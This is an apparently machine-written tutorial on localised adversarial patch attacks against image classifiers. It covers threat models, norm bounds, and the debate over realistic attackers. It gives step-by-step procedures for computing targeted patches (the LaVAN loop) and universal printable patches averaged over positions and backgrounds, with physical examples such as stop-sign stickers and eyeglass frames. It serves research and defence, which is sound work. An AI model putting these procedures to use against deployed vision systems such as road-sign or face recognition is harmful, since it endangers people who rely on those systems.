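# Adversarial attacks that change only part of an image: unlimited magnitude, limited area and physical realisation

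## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and attacks confined to one region

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, and an adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the picture that makes the program give a wrong label. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and the classifier VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. They then put a printed sticker beside the banana and photographed the table again, and VGG16 labelled the new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence.

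In a localised attack, the attacker may change only the pixels inside a limited part of the image, but may change them by any amount. If the changed part is one connected region whose original content is completely replaced, it is called a patch. Most earlier work on adversarial attacks instead changed every pixel by an amount too small for people to notice. The two kinds of attack share nearly all of their mathematics, and the older kind is easier to learn first.

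### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a picture as an array of numbers. A grey-scale image has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Many experiments with the Inception v3 classifier use colour images 299 pixels square, each of which has 268,203 numbers. Image files store the same values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and many papers give the size of a change in those units, so a change of "8" means 8/255, or about 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1.

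The classifier itself is a function $F$ that takes the array $x$ and returns one score per class. ImageNet, the collection of photographs behind most of the work here, has 1,000 classes; CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures 32 pixels square, has ten. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the notation that much of the field uses. All layers of the network except the last produce a list of raw scores $Z(x)$, the logits, which can be any numbers at all. A final step, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

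$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the outputs are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest output, and papers report that output as the "confidence". It is a poor guide to whether the label is right, as the toaster example shows. Because the outputs must add up to 1, raising one lowers the others even if their logits stay the same. This is one reason some attacks work on the logits directly.

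### How the gradient guides the attacker

Training a network means adjusting its parameters $\theta$ (its millions of weights) to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ for an image $x$ a low probability. The gradient of the loss shows, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply. An attacker uses the same calculation but keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient to change the input, as *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) explains.

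The result, $\nabla_x L$, is an array of the same shape as the image. The sign of each entry indicates whether brightening or darkening that value would raise the loss, and its size indicates how strongly the loss responds to a change in that value. One backward pass through the network yields all 268,203 entries, so the gradient takes little compute. It is only accurate for small changes around the current image, so the attacker has to compute it again after a large change.

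In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues first reported that changes found in roughly this way could be too small to see and still change the label. The altered image $x'$ is an adversarial example, and the difference $\delta = x' - x$ is the perturbation.

### What the attacker wants and knows

A success rate means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. The goal is either targeted (one chosen wrong label) or untargeted (any wrong label). For face recognition, *Accessorize to a Crime*, by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation, where a camera system must take the attacker for one particular other person, from dodging, where any other identity will do. Dodging should be easier because, as Carlini and Wagner point out, one can run a targeted attack against every wrong label and keep whichever needed the smallest change.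 They report separate results for random, easiest and hardest targets. A paper that picks only easy targets will report more alarming results than one that draws them at random.

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute the gradient, while a black-box attacker knows neither the architecture nor the parameters. Papernot and colleagues distinguish more levels, from an attacker who also has the training data to one who has only recorded inputs and outputs. An attacker with an "oracle", who can submit images and see the outputs, falls between these two.

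The attacks available to a black-box attacker depend on what the model returns. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) describes a crude random attack that needs only the predicted label, and a better one that also needs the probability of the true class. Attacks of this sort use repeated queries to estimate roughly the information that the gradient would have provided. The alternative is transfer, which works because an adversarial example computed for one model often fools another. The attacker trains a substitute model, sometimes on labels obtained by querying the target, attacks the substitute with full access to its gradients, and then tries the result on the target. *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025), a survey of patch attacks, sorts black-box patches into the same two groups.

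None of these attackers interferes with training. Someone who plants bad training data, or a hidden trigger that the network learns to respond to, has a different and in some ways greater power, even if the trigger looks like a sticker.

### Measuring a change, and the standard attack

To limit the size of a perturbation one has to measure it, and the usual measures are the $L_p$ norms:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p = \Big( \sum_i \lvert \delta_i \rvert^p \Big)^{1/p}$$

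Setting $p$ to 1 or 2 gives the $L_1$ and $L_2$ norms. $L_\infty$ is the limit as $p$ grows, and $L_0$ is a count named by analogy. Suppose one attacker changes all 10,000 pixels of a grey-scale image by 0.03 each, and another changes only 100 of them by 0.5 each.

| Norm | What it measures | All pixels by 0.03 | 100 pixels by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | Number of pixels changed | 10,000 | 100 |
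| $L_1 = \sum_i \lvert \delta_i \rvert$ | Sum of the sizes of all changes | 300 | 50 |
| $L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ | Ordinary (Euclidean) length | 3 | 5 |
| $L_\infty = \max_i \lvert \delta_i \rvert$ | Largest single change | 0.03 | 0.5 |

The second attacker's change was smaller in $L_0$ and $L_1$ but larger in $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. None of these norms shows which change a person would notice first, and Carlini and Wagner concede that none is a perfect measure of human perception. For colour images, they count a changed pixel once in $L_0$, however many of its three colour values changed.

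An L-p attack may change every pixel but must keep a chosen norm of the whole perturbation below a small bound $\epsilon$. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, write the untargeted version as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(f(x+\delta;\theta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon$$

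Here $f$ is the classifier. The standard method for solving it is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

For an $L_\infty$ bound, the formula amounts to three steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
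2. Project: wherever a value now lies more than $\epsilon$ from the original, set it back to the nearest permitted value. (A valid image also needs every value to stay between 0 and 1.)
3. Repeat from the new image, usually for a fixed number of rounds.

A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for the label the attacker wants. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. This is often enough, because many tiny changes add up. If the loss were exactly linear near $x$, the step would raise it by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, of which there are hundreds of thousands.

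PGD could get stuck at a poor solution. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture that no other method using only gradients will do much better. Their evidence comes from $L_\infty$ attacks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, so it does not directly apply to patches.

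In the formula, $S$ is the set of perturbations that the threat model allows, and it need not be defined by a bound on a norm. If step 2 instead restores every pixel outside a chosen region to its original value and lets every pixel inside the region take any value from 0 to 1, the same loop computes a localised attack. The only addition is a mask, an array of zeros and ones that marks the pixels the attacker may change.

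### The first localised attacks

The earliest attacks of this family limited how many pixels changed but did not require those pixels to be adjacent. In November 2015 Papernot and colleagues released a method, published at a conference the next year, that ranks pixels by how much changing each one would push the classifier's output towards the attacker's chosen label. They call this ranking a saliency map. On handwritten digits, the attack produced the chosen wrong label in 97% of attempts and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784.

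Attacks using physical objects came soon after. Sharif and colleagues presented printed eyeglass frames in October 2016. In July 2017, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*.

Most people credit the one-pixel attack to Su, Vargas and Sakurai, whose *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* appeared in October 2017. But Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had reported in December 2016 that strongly changing a single randomly chosen pixel was often enough to fool a network on low-resolution images within a few tries, while larger images took around 50 pixels. Su and colleagues acknowledge this work and claim the first systematic study. Brown and colleagues describe the one-pixel attack as white-box, although its search uses only the probabilities that the network returns.

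The toaster sticker of Brown and colleagues followed at the end of 2017. It was a universal patch, meant to work on many images and at many positions, whereas the eyeglasses were made for one wearer's face. In January 2018, *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) shrank the region to about 2% of the image and placed it away from the main object. The survey *From Vulnerability to Robustness* credits Brown and colleagues with the first adversarial patch. This is fair if a patch has to be reusable, but earlier attacks such as the eyeglasses also count if a patch is any changed region.

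Later work mostly varied the method. The survey's timeline includes patches that image-generating networks design to look natural, and patches computed from predicted labels alone. Localised attacks also need not be conspicuous. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) adds noise to the original pixels inside a mask rather than replacing them.

### Three grades of evidence

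The claim that a patch fools a classifier can rest on three quite different tests.

The easiest is digital insertion, where software overwrites part of a stored image and passes the result to the model. This makes it practical to test many images; Brown and colleagues tried each patch size on 400. It also gives the attacker exact control over every pixel, which nobody has over a printed object. Karmon and colleagues state that they do not attempt a physical attack. In one of their two settings, the patch takes values outside the 0 to 1 range, which no image file, printer or screen can reproduce.

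A stronger test is to print the patch and photograph it. The camera's distance and angle vary, the light changes, and the printer gets some colours wrong. An attack that still works under these conditions is physically realised. Examples are the banana photograph, the eyeglass frames and the road-sign stickers. In these experiments, though, the researchers generally had their own copy of the model. Eykholt and colleagues filmed their stop sign from a moving car and then ran the frames through classifiers they had built, so the experiment did not involve the car's own systems.

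The hardest test is to attack a deployed system that somebody else built and that the attacker can use only as an ordinary user would. Brown and colleagues made one small attempt, pointing a phone application called Demitasse at their printed patch. They found "some transferability", but only when the patch filled a significant fraction of the picture, and they give no success rate. They suggest the attack may have been weak partly because they had not optimised the patch for printing.

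The field's terminology does not clearly separate the first two tests. Sharif and colleagues use "physically realizable" for attacks that they later printed and wore. Wu and colleagues use the same phrase for stickers and glasses that they only simulate on digital images, setting aside viewpoint and printability. They state this openly, explaining that their purpose is defence and that they will use "physical" and "physically realizable" interchangeably. A reader who misses that explanation could easily mistake their results for camera tests. It is safer to reserve "physically realisable" for an attack of a kind that someone could make as an object, and "physically realised" for one that someone has made and photographed.

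Defenders can reasonably test a model against simulated stickers instead of real ones. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) treats a model's accuracy under simulated stickers as a lower bound on its accuracy under real ones, since errors in making and photographing a sticker would tend to weaken the attack. Wu and colleagues likewise regard the simulated attacker as somewhat stronger than a real one. A digital success rate is therefore not proof of physical danger, because the physical rate will probably be lower. The lower bound also applies only to the attacks that the researchers simulated, and an attacker with a larger sticker or a better method for choosing where to put it could still reduce accuracy further.

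## Limiting how much of the image changes, not how strongly

The size of the sticker matters so much because it is almost the only limit on a patch attacker, whereas an L-p attacker is limited in how strongly it can change the image. Writing down the set of images that each attacker may produce from an original image $x$ makes the two easier to compare.

### Two sets of permitted images

An attacker with an $L_\infty$ bound may produce any image in the set

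$$B(x) = \{\, x' \in [0,1]^n : \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon \,\}$$

where $n$ is the number of values in the image. The field calls this set a ball, though for $L_\infty$ it is really a box centred on $x$.

A patch attacker may produce any image in the set

$$P(x) = \{\, (1-m) \odot x + m \odot d \; : \; m \in M,\; d \in [0,1]^n \,\}$$

Here $m$ is the mask, $d$ is the attacker's content, and $\odot$ multiplies two arrays entry by entry, so the attacker's value appears wherever the mask is 1. $M$ is the set of permitted masks, for example a 32-pixel square at every possible position. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) defines the attack this way and lets the region lie anywhere, even on top of the main object. *CertMask* (2025) uses the same formula for a rectangle of known size. Some papers, including *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), swap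 the zeros and ones, so a 1 in their masks marks a pixel the attacker cannot change.

The second definition contains no $\epsilon$, so the attacker may alter the region "with no bound on pixel magnitude" (Mehrotra, Bhusal et al., *Concept-Based Masking*, 2025).

The other difference is that an L-p attacker adds something to the picture, while a patch attacker replaces part of it. If a grey pixel has the value 0.2 in one photograph and 0.8 in another, adding 0.03 gives 0.23 and 0.83, and the original picture is still visible. Replacing the pixel with 0.9 in both photographs erases the original values, and the perturbation is 0.7 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

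For a single known image, this distinction is only a matter of notation, since the perturbation is $m \odot (d - x)$. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a training method for object detectors, writes a patch as a masked perturbation with a large $L_\infty$ bound, such as 1. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a bound of 1 allows any change within the mask. The distinction matters when the attacker does not know the image in advance, because the maker of a universal patch can fix $d$, but the perturbation will be different in every scene.

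Replacement also destroys whatever was under the patch. *Reversible Attack Based on Local Visible Adversarial Perturbation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a patch designed to stop unauthorised classifiers from identifying an image correctly, but which authorised users can remove. To let them recover the original, the method has to compress the covered part of the image and hide the data in the pixels outside the patch.

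### A worked comparison

A colour image 224 pixels square has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 values. One attacker may change every value by up to 8/255. Another may replace a square of 32 × 32 pixels, which is 1,024 pixels (2.04% of the image) or 3,072 values. The table gives the largest perturbation each can make.

| Norm | $L_\infty$ bound of 8/255 | Free 32 × 32 patch |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ (pixels) | 50,176 | 1,024 |
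| $L_1$ | about 4,722 | 3,072 |
| $L_2$ | about 12.2 | about 55.4 |
| $L_\infty$ | about 0.031 | 1 |

For the first attacker, $L_1$ is 150,528 × 8/255 and $L_2$ is 8/255 times the square root of 150,528. For the patch, $L_2$ is the square root of 3,072. The patch reaches its maximum figures only if every value it covers was exactly 0 or 1 and the attacker flips them all. Over a mid-grey surface, no value can change by more than 0.5, which halves the patch's last three figures. Its $L_2$ norm would then be 27.7, still more than twice the first attacker's.

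Which attacker can make the larger change depends on the norm, as with the two grey-scale changes compared earlier, and on the size of the patch. A patch of only 7 × 7 pixels has about the same maximum $L_2$ norm as the 8/255 bound, but a patch needs to be about 40 × 40 pixels to exceed the bound in $L_1$.

Neither attacker can produce every image the other can. The patch attacker can turn a black pixel white, which the $L_\infty$ limit forbids, but cannot brighten the whole image by 0.01, which that limit allows. The only images both can produce are those with a faint change inside one square. The $L_\infty$ attacker has far more images to choose from. If the image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, the number of images available to that attacker has about 185,000 digits (assuming no original value lies very close to 0 or 255), compared with about 7,400 digits for the patch attacker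 over all 37,249 positions. However, the patch attacker's options include much stronger local changes.

A patch defence has to assume something about the patch's area. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang and colleagues justify assuming a known patch size by pointing out that L-p defences also need to know the norm and the magnitude $\epsilon$ in advance. Their main test on ImageNet uses a square covering 2% of the pixels, and Mehrotra and colleagues test 1%, 2% and 3%. For faces, *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath, 2020) uses simulated eyeglass frames covering 2.6% of the image, a square covering 2.5% and an eye patch covering 10%.

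### Why attackers leave the strength free

The best reason to limit area rather than magnitude is that most real objects are opaque. A sticker hides the surface under it, and an attacker can use black ink as easily as ink that nearly matches the background. To stay within an $L_\infty$ bound, the attacker would have to match the sticker's colours to the surface beneath, which takes extra work and weakens the attack.

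A full L-p attack also requires control over every other pixel in the camera's view, including the sky and the road. *PatchGuard* describes changes across a whole object as "not always practical", and Li and colleagues call changes to all pixels physically unrealistic. This objection is convincing for the background but less so for a single object, because an attacker can repaint or reprint an entire object, as researchers have done.

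Brown and colleagues add that many systems run with no person checking each input, so the attacker need not hide anything. That is often true, but it doesn't explain why the attacker would change only part of the image. If nobody looks at the image, the attacker could change the other 98% too, for example by holding a photograph of a toaster in front of the camera. The limit on area must come from something else, usually what the attacker can reach, since someone who can put a sticker on a stop sign still cannot repaint the street.

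A strange-looking object may fail where people are looking. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) discuss a checkpoint with both a face-recognition camera and a guard. They argue that an attacker would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which fools both, to printed glasses that fool only the camera.

A visible sticker might also escape suspicion. Brown and colleagues suggest that people who notice the patch may take it for art. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) points out that stickers on road signs are common, do not stop people from reading the signs, and are not removed quickly. Both points are plausible, and the second matches everyday experience, but Brown and colleagues did not ask any observers what they thought of the toaster sticker. Whether a patch looks innocent surely depends on where it is. A bright swirl that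 goes unnoticed on a lamp post would attract attention on a passport photograph.

Strong changes make a physical attack easier, because printing and photography distort colours and a strong change leaves more room for error. But they are not essential, so the weakest argument is that a physical attack has to be strong because a camera loses very small changes. Brown and colleagues themselves cite two experiments in which faint changes survived. Kurakin and colleagues printed entire altered images, which still fooled classifiers under different lighting and orientations. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a subtly altered turtle that networks classified as a rifle from different angles.

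### Do small-norm bounds answer a real threat?

Gilmer and colleagues put the burden of proof on the other side and asked which real attacker would ever accept a small-norm limit. They sorted attackers by what the attack has to preserve:

- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** the attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways that no person could detect.
- **Content-preserving perturbation:** the attacker receives an image and may change it in any way that keeps its content.
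- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may make any input that looks real to a person.
- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker may make any input that carries a certain content, such as an advertisement in a spam message.
- **Unconstrained input:** the attacker may make anything at all.

Gilmer and colleagues then looked for real cases of each kind of attack. In a content-preserving attack, someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past copyright filters but keep the match watchable, and viewers will tolerate odd cropping. A banned person who tries to walk past cameras and guards needs to look unsuspicious, while a thief unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition can show it anything. They found no compelling example for the indistinguishable category. Subtlety often helped the attacker by making the attack easier to deny or slower to discover, but an attacker who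 failed with a faint change could always try a stronger one. Yet by their count, well over fifty recent papers assumed that the attacker starts from a random image and keeps an L-p norm small.

Their best-known example is the stop sign. Many papers justified research on tiny perturbations by saying that an attacker might alter a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could knock the sign over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and always stops the classifier from detecting a stop sign. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers of self-driving cars have to handle missing signs anyway.

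The objection also applies to stickers, as they acknowledge. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers take more effort and skill than putting a bag over the sign or pasting a picture of a different sign on top. The natural reply is that passers-by will notice a bag and remove it, whereas a stickered sign still looks like a stop sign to people and may stay up for months. If so, a patch on a road sign is mainly useful to an attacker who needs people to keep seeing the true sign. This is a content-preserving attack in the taxonomy above.

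Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on handwritten digits, using the classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3. The attack could not change any pixel within two steps of a bright one (a value above 0.7), but it could change the remaining background pixels by any amount. People could still read the digits, but the classifier's accuracy under attack was 0%. Drawing one line across the image at a random angle also worked well. This required no access to the model's parameters and took a median of six tries to cause an error. The background changes were so large in every norm that a ball big enough to include them would also include images of other digits, so training with a larger $\epsilon$ could not have solved the problem.

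Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the Gilmer paper, defends keeping norm bounds because they make a good test problem. Scoring a classifier on an altered image requires knowing the image's true class, and asking people to label every attacked image is slow and expensive. If $\epsilon$ is small enough that no permitted change can alter the true class, the attacked image can keep the original's label, and a computer can do all the scoring. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) calls this norm-bounded problem a "toy game" and compares it to the fruit flies that geneticists study. He values it for its clarity and difficulty, and says it is not a current security problem.

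Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, agree that the L-p threat model is very limited but still think it useful, because a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks. This is a judgement from experience, not a theorem. Since neither set in the worked example contains the other, a classifier could in principle fail on faint changes and still resist every 32 × 32 patch.

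Both sides thus accept that L-p robustness is a toy problem, but they dispute whether solving it would help with anything else. Goodfellow and his co-authors, who originally proposed the problem, had hoped it would. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues judged that the best solutions mostly optimised the metric directly and did not seem to generalise to other threat models. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that the toy problem itself remains largely unsolved, so nobody has yet seen what a full solution would bring.

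### Keeping the true class visible

Rando and colleagues also explain why the attacker needs some limit: "replacing a cat by a dog is not an interesting attack". An attack counts only if the image still shows its labelled class. The terms "unrestricted" and "unconstrained", which some papers use for patch attacks, are therefore not literal. The attacker has to stay within the permitted area and the valid pixel range (though a few digital attacks exceed that range), and a printed patch can use only colours that a printer can produce. A person also still has to recognise the true class. This last condition is not part of the definition of $P(x)$, and in practice researchers rely on the small area to meet it.

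L-p bounds have the same weakness. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes to handwritten digits that would alter which digit people see. They turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. In a larger test, they made 100 altered digits for each norm and showed them to several people. They counted a change as successful if more than 70% agreed on the same new digit. With an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.4, the automated method succeeded on 37% of the images, and changes made by hand succeeded on 88%.

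One classifier was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change within that bound. It agreed with the human labellers on only 12% of the handmade images, because it kept giving the original label, as the proof guaranteed, after the digit had become a different one.

The 20 pixels that turned the 3 into a 5 are 2.6% of a 784-pixel image, the same share as the eyeglass frames that Arvinte and colleagues simulate. Digits are much simpler than photographs, and these pixels did not have to form a solid block. Still, the example shows that limiting a change to a small area, like limiting it to a small norm, does not guarantee that the label stays the same.

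Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one photograph and a hermit crab with a strawberry in another, at $L_2$ distances of 19 and 22. Both distances lie between the 12.2 that the 8/255 bound allows in the worked example and the 55.4 that a 32 × 32 patch can reach, though the comparison is rough because $L_2$ distances grow with the size of the image. An $L_2$ bound loose enough to permit every such patch would probably also permit replacing the object with another.

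Nobody has found a measure of distance that solves this problem. In a behavioural experiment, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures with the point at which people just notice a difference. None matched, and the closest, the $L_3$ norm, still varied a good deal. For example, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) explains, people hardly notice small shifts and rotations, but these produce a large distance in any $L_p$ norm.

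Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one could label any new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

An area limit fails most clearly when the patch covers the object. *PatchCleanser* relies on the fact that people can usually still recognise a dog with one or two masks over the picture. This works for a dog that fills the frame, but a 32 × 32 patch could completely hide a bird 25 pixels across, and then nobody could tell the right label from the picture. An automated test would still count a wrong label as a success for the attack. *PatchGuard* and *PatchCleanser* both allow the patch anywhere, so some of the failures they count could be cases where the patch hid the object. There are probably few such cases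 with patches covering 2% of the image, because the main object in an ImageNet photograph is usually much larger than that.

Faces are a harder case because the strongest patch attack also removes some of the evidence a human judge would use. When Arvinte and colleagues searched for the best place to put a square patch on a face, they mostly found it around the eyes, which people also rely on to recognise each other. Large patches can also cause problems when used in training. Li and colleagues found that doubling the patch size made their detectors much less robust, and they guess this is partly because a large patch can remove the information about the whole object.

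A patch can also make the "wrong" label partly right, because a picture of a table with a photograph of a toaster pasted onto it does contain a toaster. Brown and colleagues used such a photograph as their control, and it fooled the classifiers much less often than the computed patches did. Most of the computed patches' effect therefore comes from something other than adding a recognisable object.

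The alternative to limiting a norm or an area is to have people judge what the image shows. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image, as long as human judges agreed that it clearly showed a bird or clearly showed a bicycle. The model could abstain, but a single confident mistake would defeat it. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) likewise allowed large, visible changes that did not affect what people saw in the picture. Such rules directly apply the real requirement, that the image's content is clear to people, but they need the human labelling that norm bounds were meant to avoid.

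### Local changes can be faint, and strong changes can be everywhere

A local change does not have to be strong. Brown and colleagues also made camouflaged patches by adding the constraint $\lVert p - p_{\text{orig}} \rVert_\infty < \epsilon$ to the optimisation, which keeps the patch $p$ close to a chosen design $p_{\text{orig}}$. The constraint limits the patch's distance from the design, not from the photograph underneath, so the patch looks like an ordinary sticker but still replaces the pixels it covers. Other attacks, including some that aim to be invisible, limit how much the original pixels change.

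Physical attacks don't have to be local either. The printed images and the turtle carried faint changes over their whole surface, as did a full-size poster of a stop sign that Eykholt and colleagues printed. Attacks can also be strong and widespread. Li and colleagues describe clothing that hides the wearer from person detectors using computed patterns over most of its surface. Detectors trained only on small patches did poorly against this clothing, so Li and colleagues train detectors on a strong patch combined with a faint change of up to 4/255 across the whole image.

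## Computing the contents of a patch

Once an attacker has chosen a region, they can use the network's gradient to compute the pixels to put there. For one known photograph and one fixed position, this takes only a small change to the PGD loop described earlier. A universal patch has to work on photographs the attacker has never seen, so the attacker runs the loop over many photographs and positions together. Fooling a model the attacker has never seen is even harder.

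### One photograph and one position

Karmon and colleagues call their attack LaVAN, short for "localized and visible adversarial noise". It is a white-box, targeted attack. The attacker chooses a photograph $x$, a mask $m$ and a target label $\hat y$, starts with a black region and repeats these steps:

1. Insert the current patch content $d$ into the photograph: $x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot d$.
2. Run the network on $x'$ and find $c$, the label with the highest logit apart from the target.
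3. Compute the gradient of $Z(x')_{\hat y} - Z(x')_c$ with respect to the image, keep only the entries inside the mask, and add a small multiple $\alpha$ of them to the patch:

$$d \leftarrow d + \alpha \, m \odot \nabla_{x'}\big(Z(x')_{\hat y} - Z(x')_c\big)$$

4. If the result has to be a valid image, clip every patch value to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Stop once the network gives the target a probability of at least 90%, or after 10,000 rounds.

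Each round raises the target's logit and lowers that of its strongest rival. The softmax formula gives the difference between them a simple meaning:

$$Z(x')_{\hat y} - Z(x')_c = \ln \frac{F(x')_{\hat y}}{F(x')_c}$$

If these two labels shared all the probability, the target would reach 90% when its logit exceeded the other's by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Karmon and colleagues say that using logits speeds up the search. The target's probability would be a poor guide at the start because it hardly changes. If it is 0.0001, raising the target's logit by 0.1 adds only about 0.00001.

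The original paper is inconsistent about signs. Its equation maximises the difference, but its pseudocode subtracts the gradient, which would reduce it. Its text also puts a minus sign in front of the patch where the pseudocode has a plus. The steps above add in both places. The paper is also inconsistent about which label's score to lower. The equation uses the original label throughout, while the pseudocode uses the highest-scoring one. Lowering the highest-scoring label makes more sense, since a third label may overtake the original as the original's score falls. But the attacker has to exclude the target when finding the highest-scoring label. Otherwise the two terms would cancel as soon as the target scored highest, and the patch would stop changing before the target reached 90%.

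Karmon and colleagues tested the attack on Inception v3 with a 42 × 42 pixel patch in a 299 × 299 image. The patch covered about 2% of the image, or 5,292 of its 268,203 values. They chose photographs and target labels at random and put the patch near a corner, where it was least likely to cover the main object.

The experiments used two settings. In the "image domain", patch values stay between 0 and 1. In the "network domain", step 4 is omitted and the values have no limits, which the paper compares to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. There, the patch produced the target label with at least 90% confidence in 79% of cases. It made the target the top label in 91% and caused some error in 98%. The top label for one photograph changed from "lifeboat" at 89.2% confidence to "Scotch terrier" at 99.8%.

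The number of trials behind these rates is unclear. Karmon and colleagues describe 100 combinations of photograph, target and position, but give the 79% as a share of 110 and later report 75 successes out of 100. The discrepancy is small and doesn't change the conclusion. A bigger limitation is that all three rates come from the network domain, so they don't show how often the attack would succeed with a valid image.

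In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) later filled this gap by running the attack on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs to evaluate a defence. They kept the pixel values within the valid range, placed the patch at random along the border and allowed up to 1,000 rounds per photograph. Without a defence, the 42 × 42 pixel patch reduced Inception v3's accuracy from 75.61% to 11.00%, and a 60 × 60 patch, about 4% of the image, reduced it to 0.78%. The attack aimed at a random target label each time, but these figures count any wrong label, so they do not show how often the model predicted the target.

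A patch made this way is fragile. When Karmon and colleagues moved one by a single pixel in any direction, the network returned to the original label with high confidence. Moving the patch to another photograph also failed unless they copied a border of the surrounding picture with it. Naseer and colleagues also report that a small change of position defeats the attack. This is not very surprising, because the loop tested the patch in only one exact position on one background, and nothing in it favoured content that would work elsewhere.

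A patch that must be placed with pixel accuracy is usable by an attacker who can edit the final image file, but not by one with a printed sticker, because nobody can position a sticker that precisely in a camera's view.

### Averaging over positions, angles and backgrounds

Athalye and colleagues, who made the turtle that networks classified as a rifle, addressed this problem with expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises a perturbation for its average effect over many randomly sampled views. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that the random transformation for the turtle was the rendering of a 3D model as a picture. Athalye's team varied the viewpoint and lighting, and added errors to each colour channel because printers do not reproduce colours exactly. They then adjusted the turtle's surface texture until it worked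 across these views.

Brown and colleagues applied the same idea to a patch and also averaged over backgrounds. Their universal patch is the $p$ that makes this average as large as possible:

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[\log F\big(A(p,x,t,l)\big)_{\hat y}\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a random training photograph, $t$ is a random rotation and change of scale, and $l$ is a random position. The operator $A$ transforms the patch by $t$ and pastes it onto the photograph at position $l$, and $F(\cdot)_{\hat y}$ is the probability that the network gives the target label. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all these random choices. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so each optimisation step estimates it from a sample:

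1. Draw some photographs, and for each one a position, an angle and a scale.
2. Rotate and resize a copy of the current patch for each photograph and paste it in. The mask rotates and changes size along with the patch.
3. Run the network on each patched photograph and take the logarithm of the target's probability.
4. Trace the gradient back through the pasting and the rotation to the patch itself. Each pixel of a rotated copy is a weighted average of a few pixels in the patch, so its gradient is shared out among those pixels with the same weights.
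5. Average the gradients over the sample, move the patch a small step in that direction, and clip it to valid values.

The photographs and the network stay fixed, and each step updates the patch from the previous step. Content that works against one background but fails against others receives conflicting gradients, which partly cancel when averaged.

Taking the logarithm favours patches that work moderately well in every view. Suppose one patch gives the target a probability of 0.9 in half of all views and 0.001 in the rest, while another gives 0.4 in every view. The first has the higher average probability, 0.45 against 0.40. But its average logarithm is about −3.5, lower than the second patch's −0.9, so the search selects the second.

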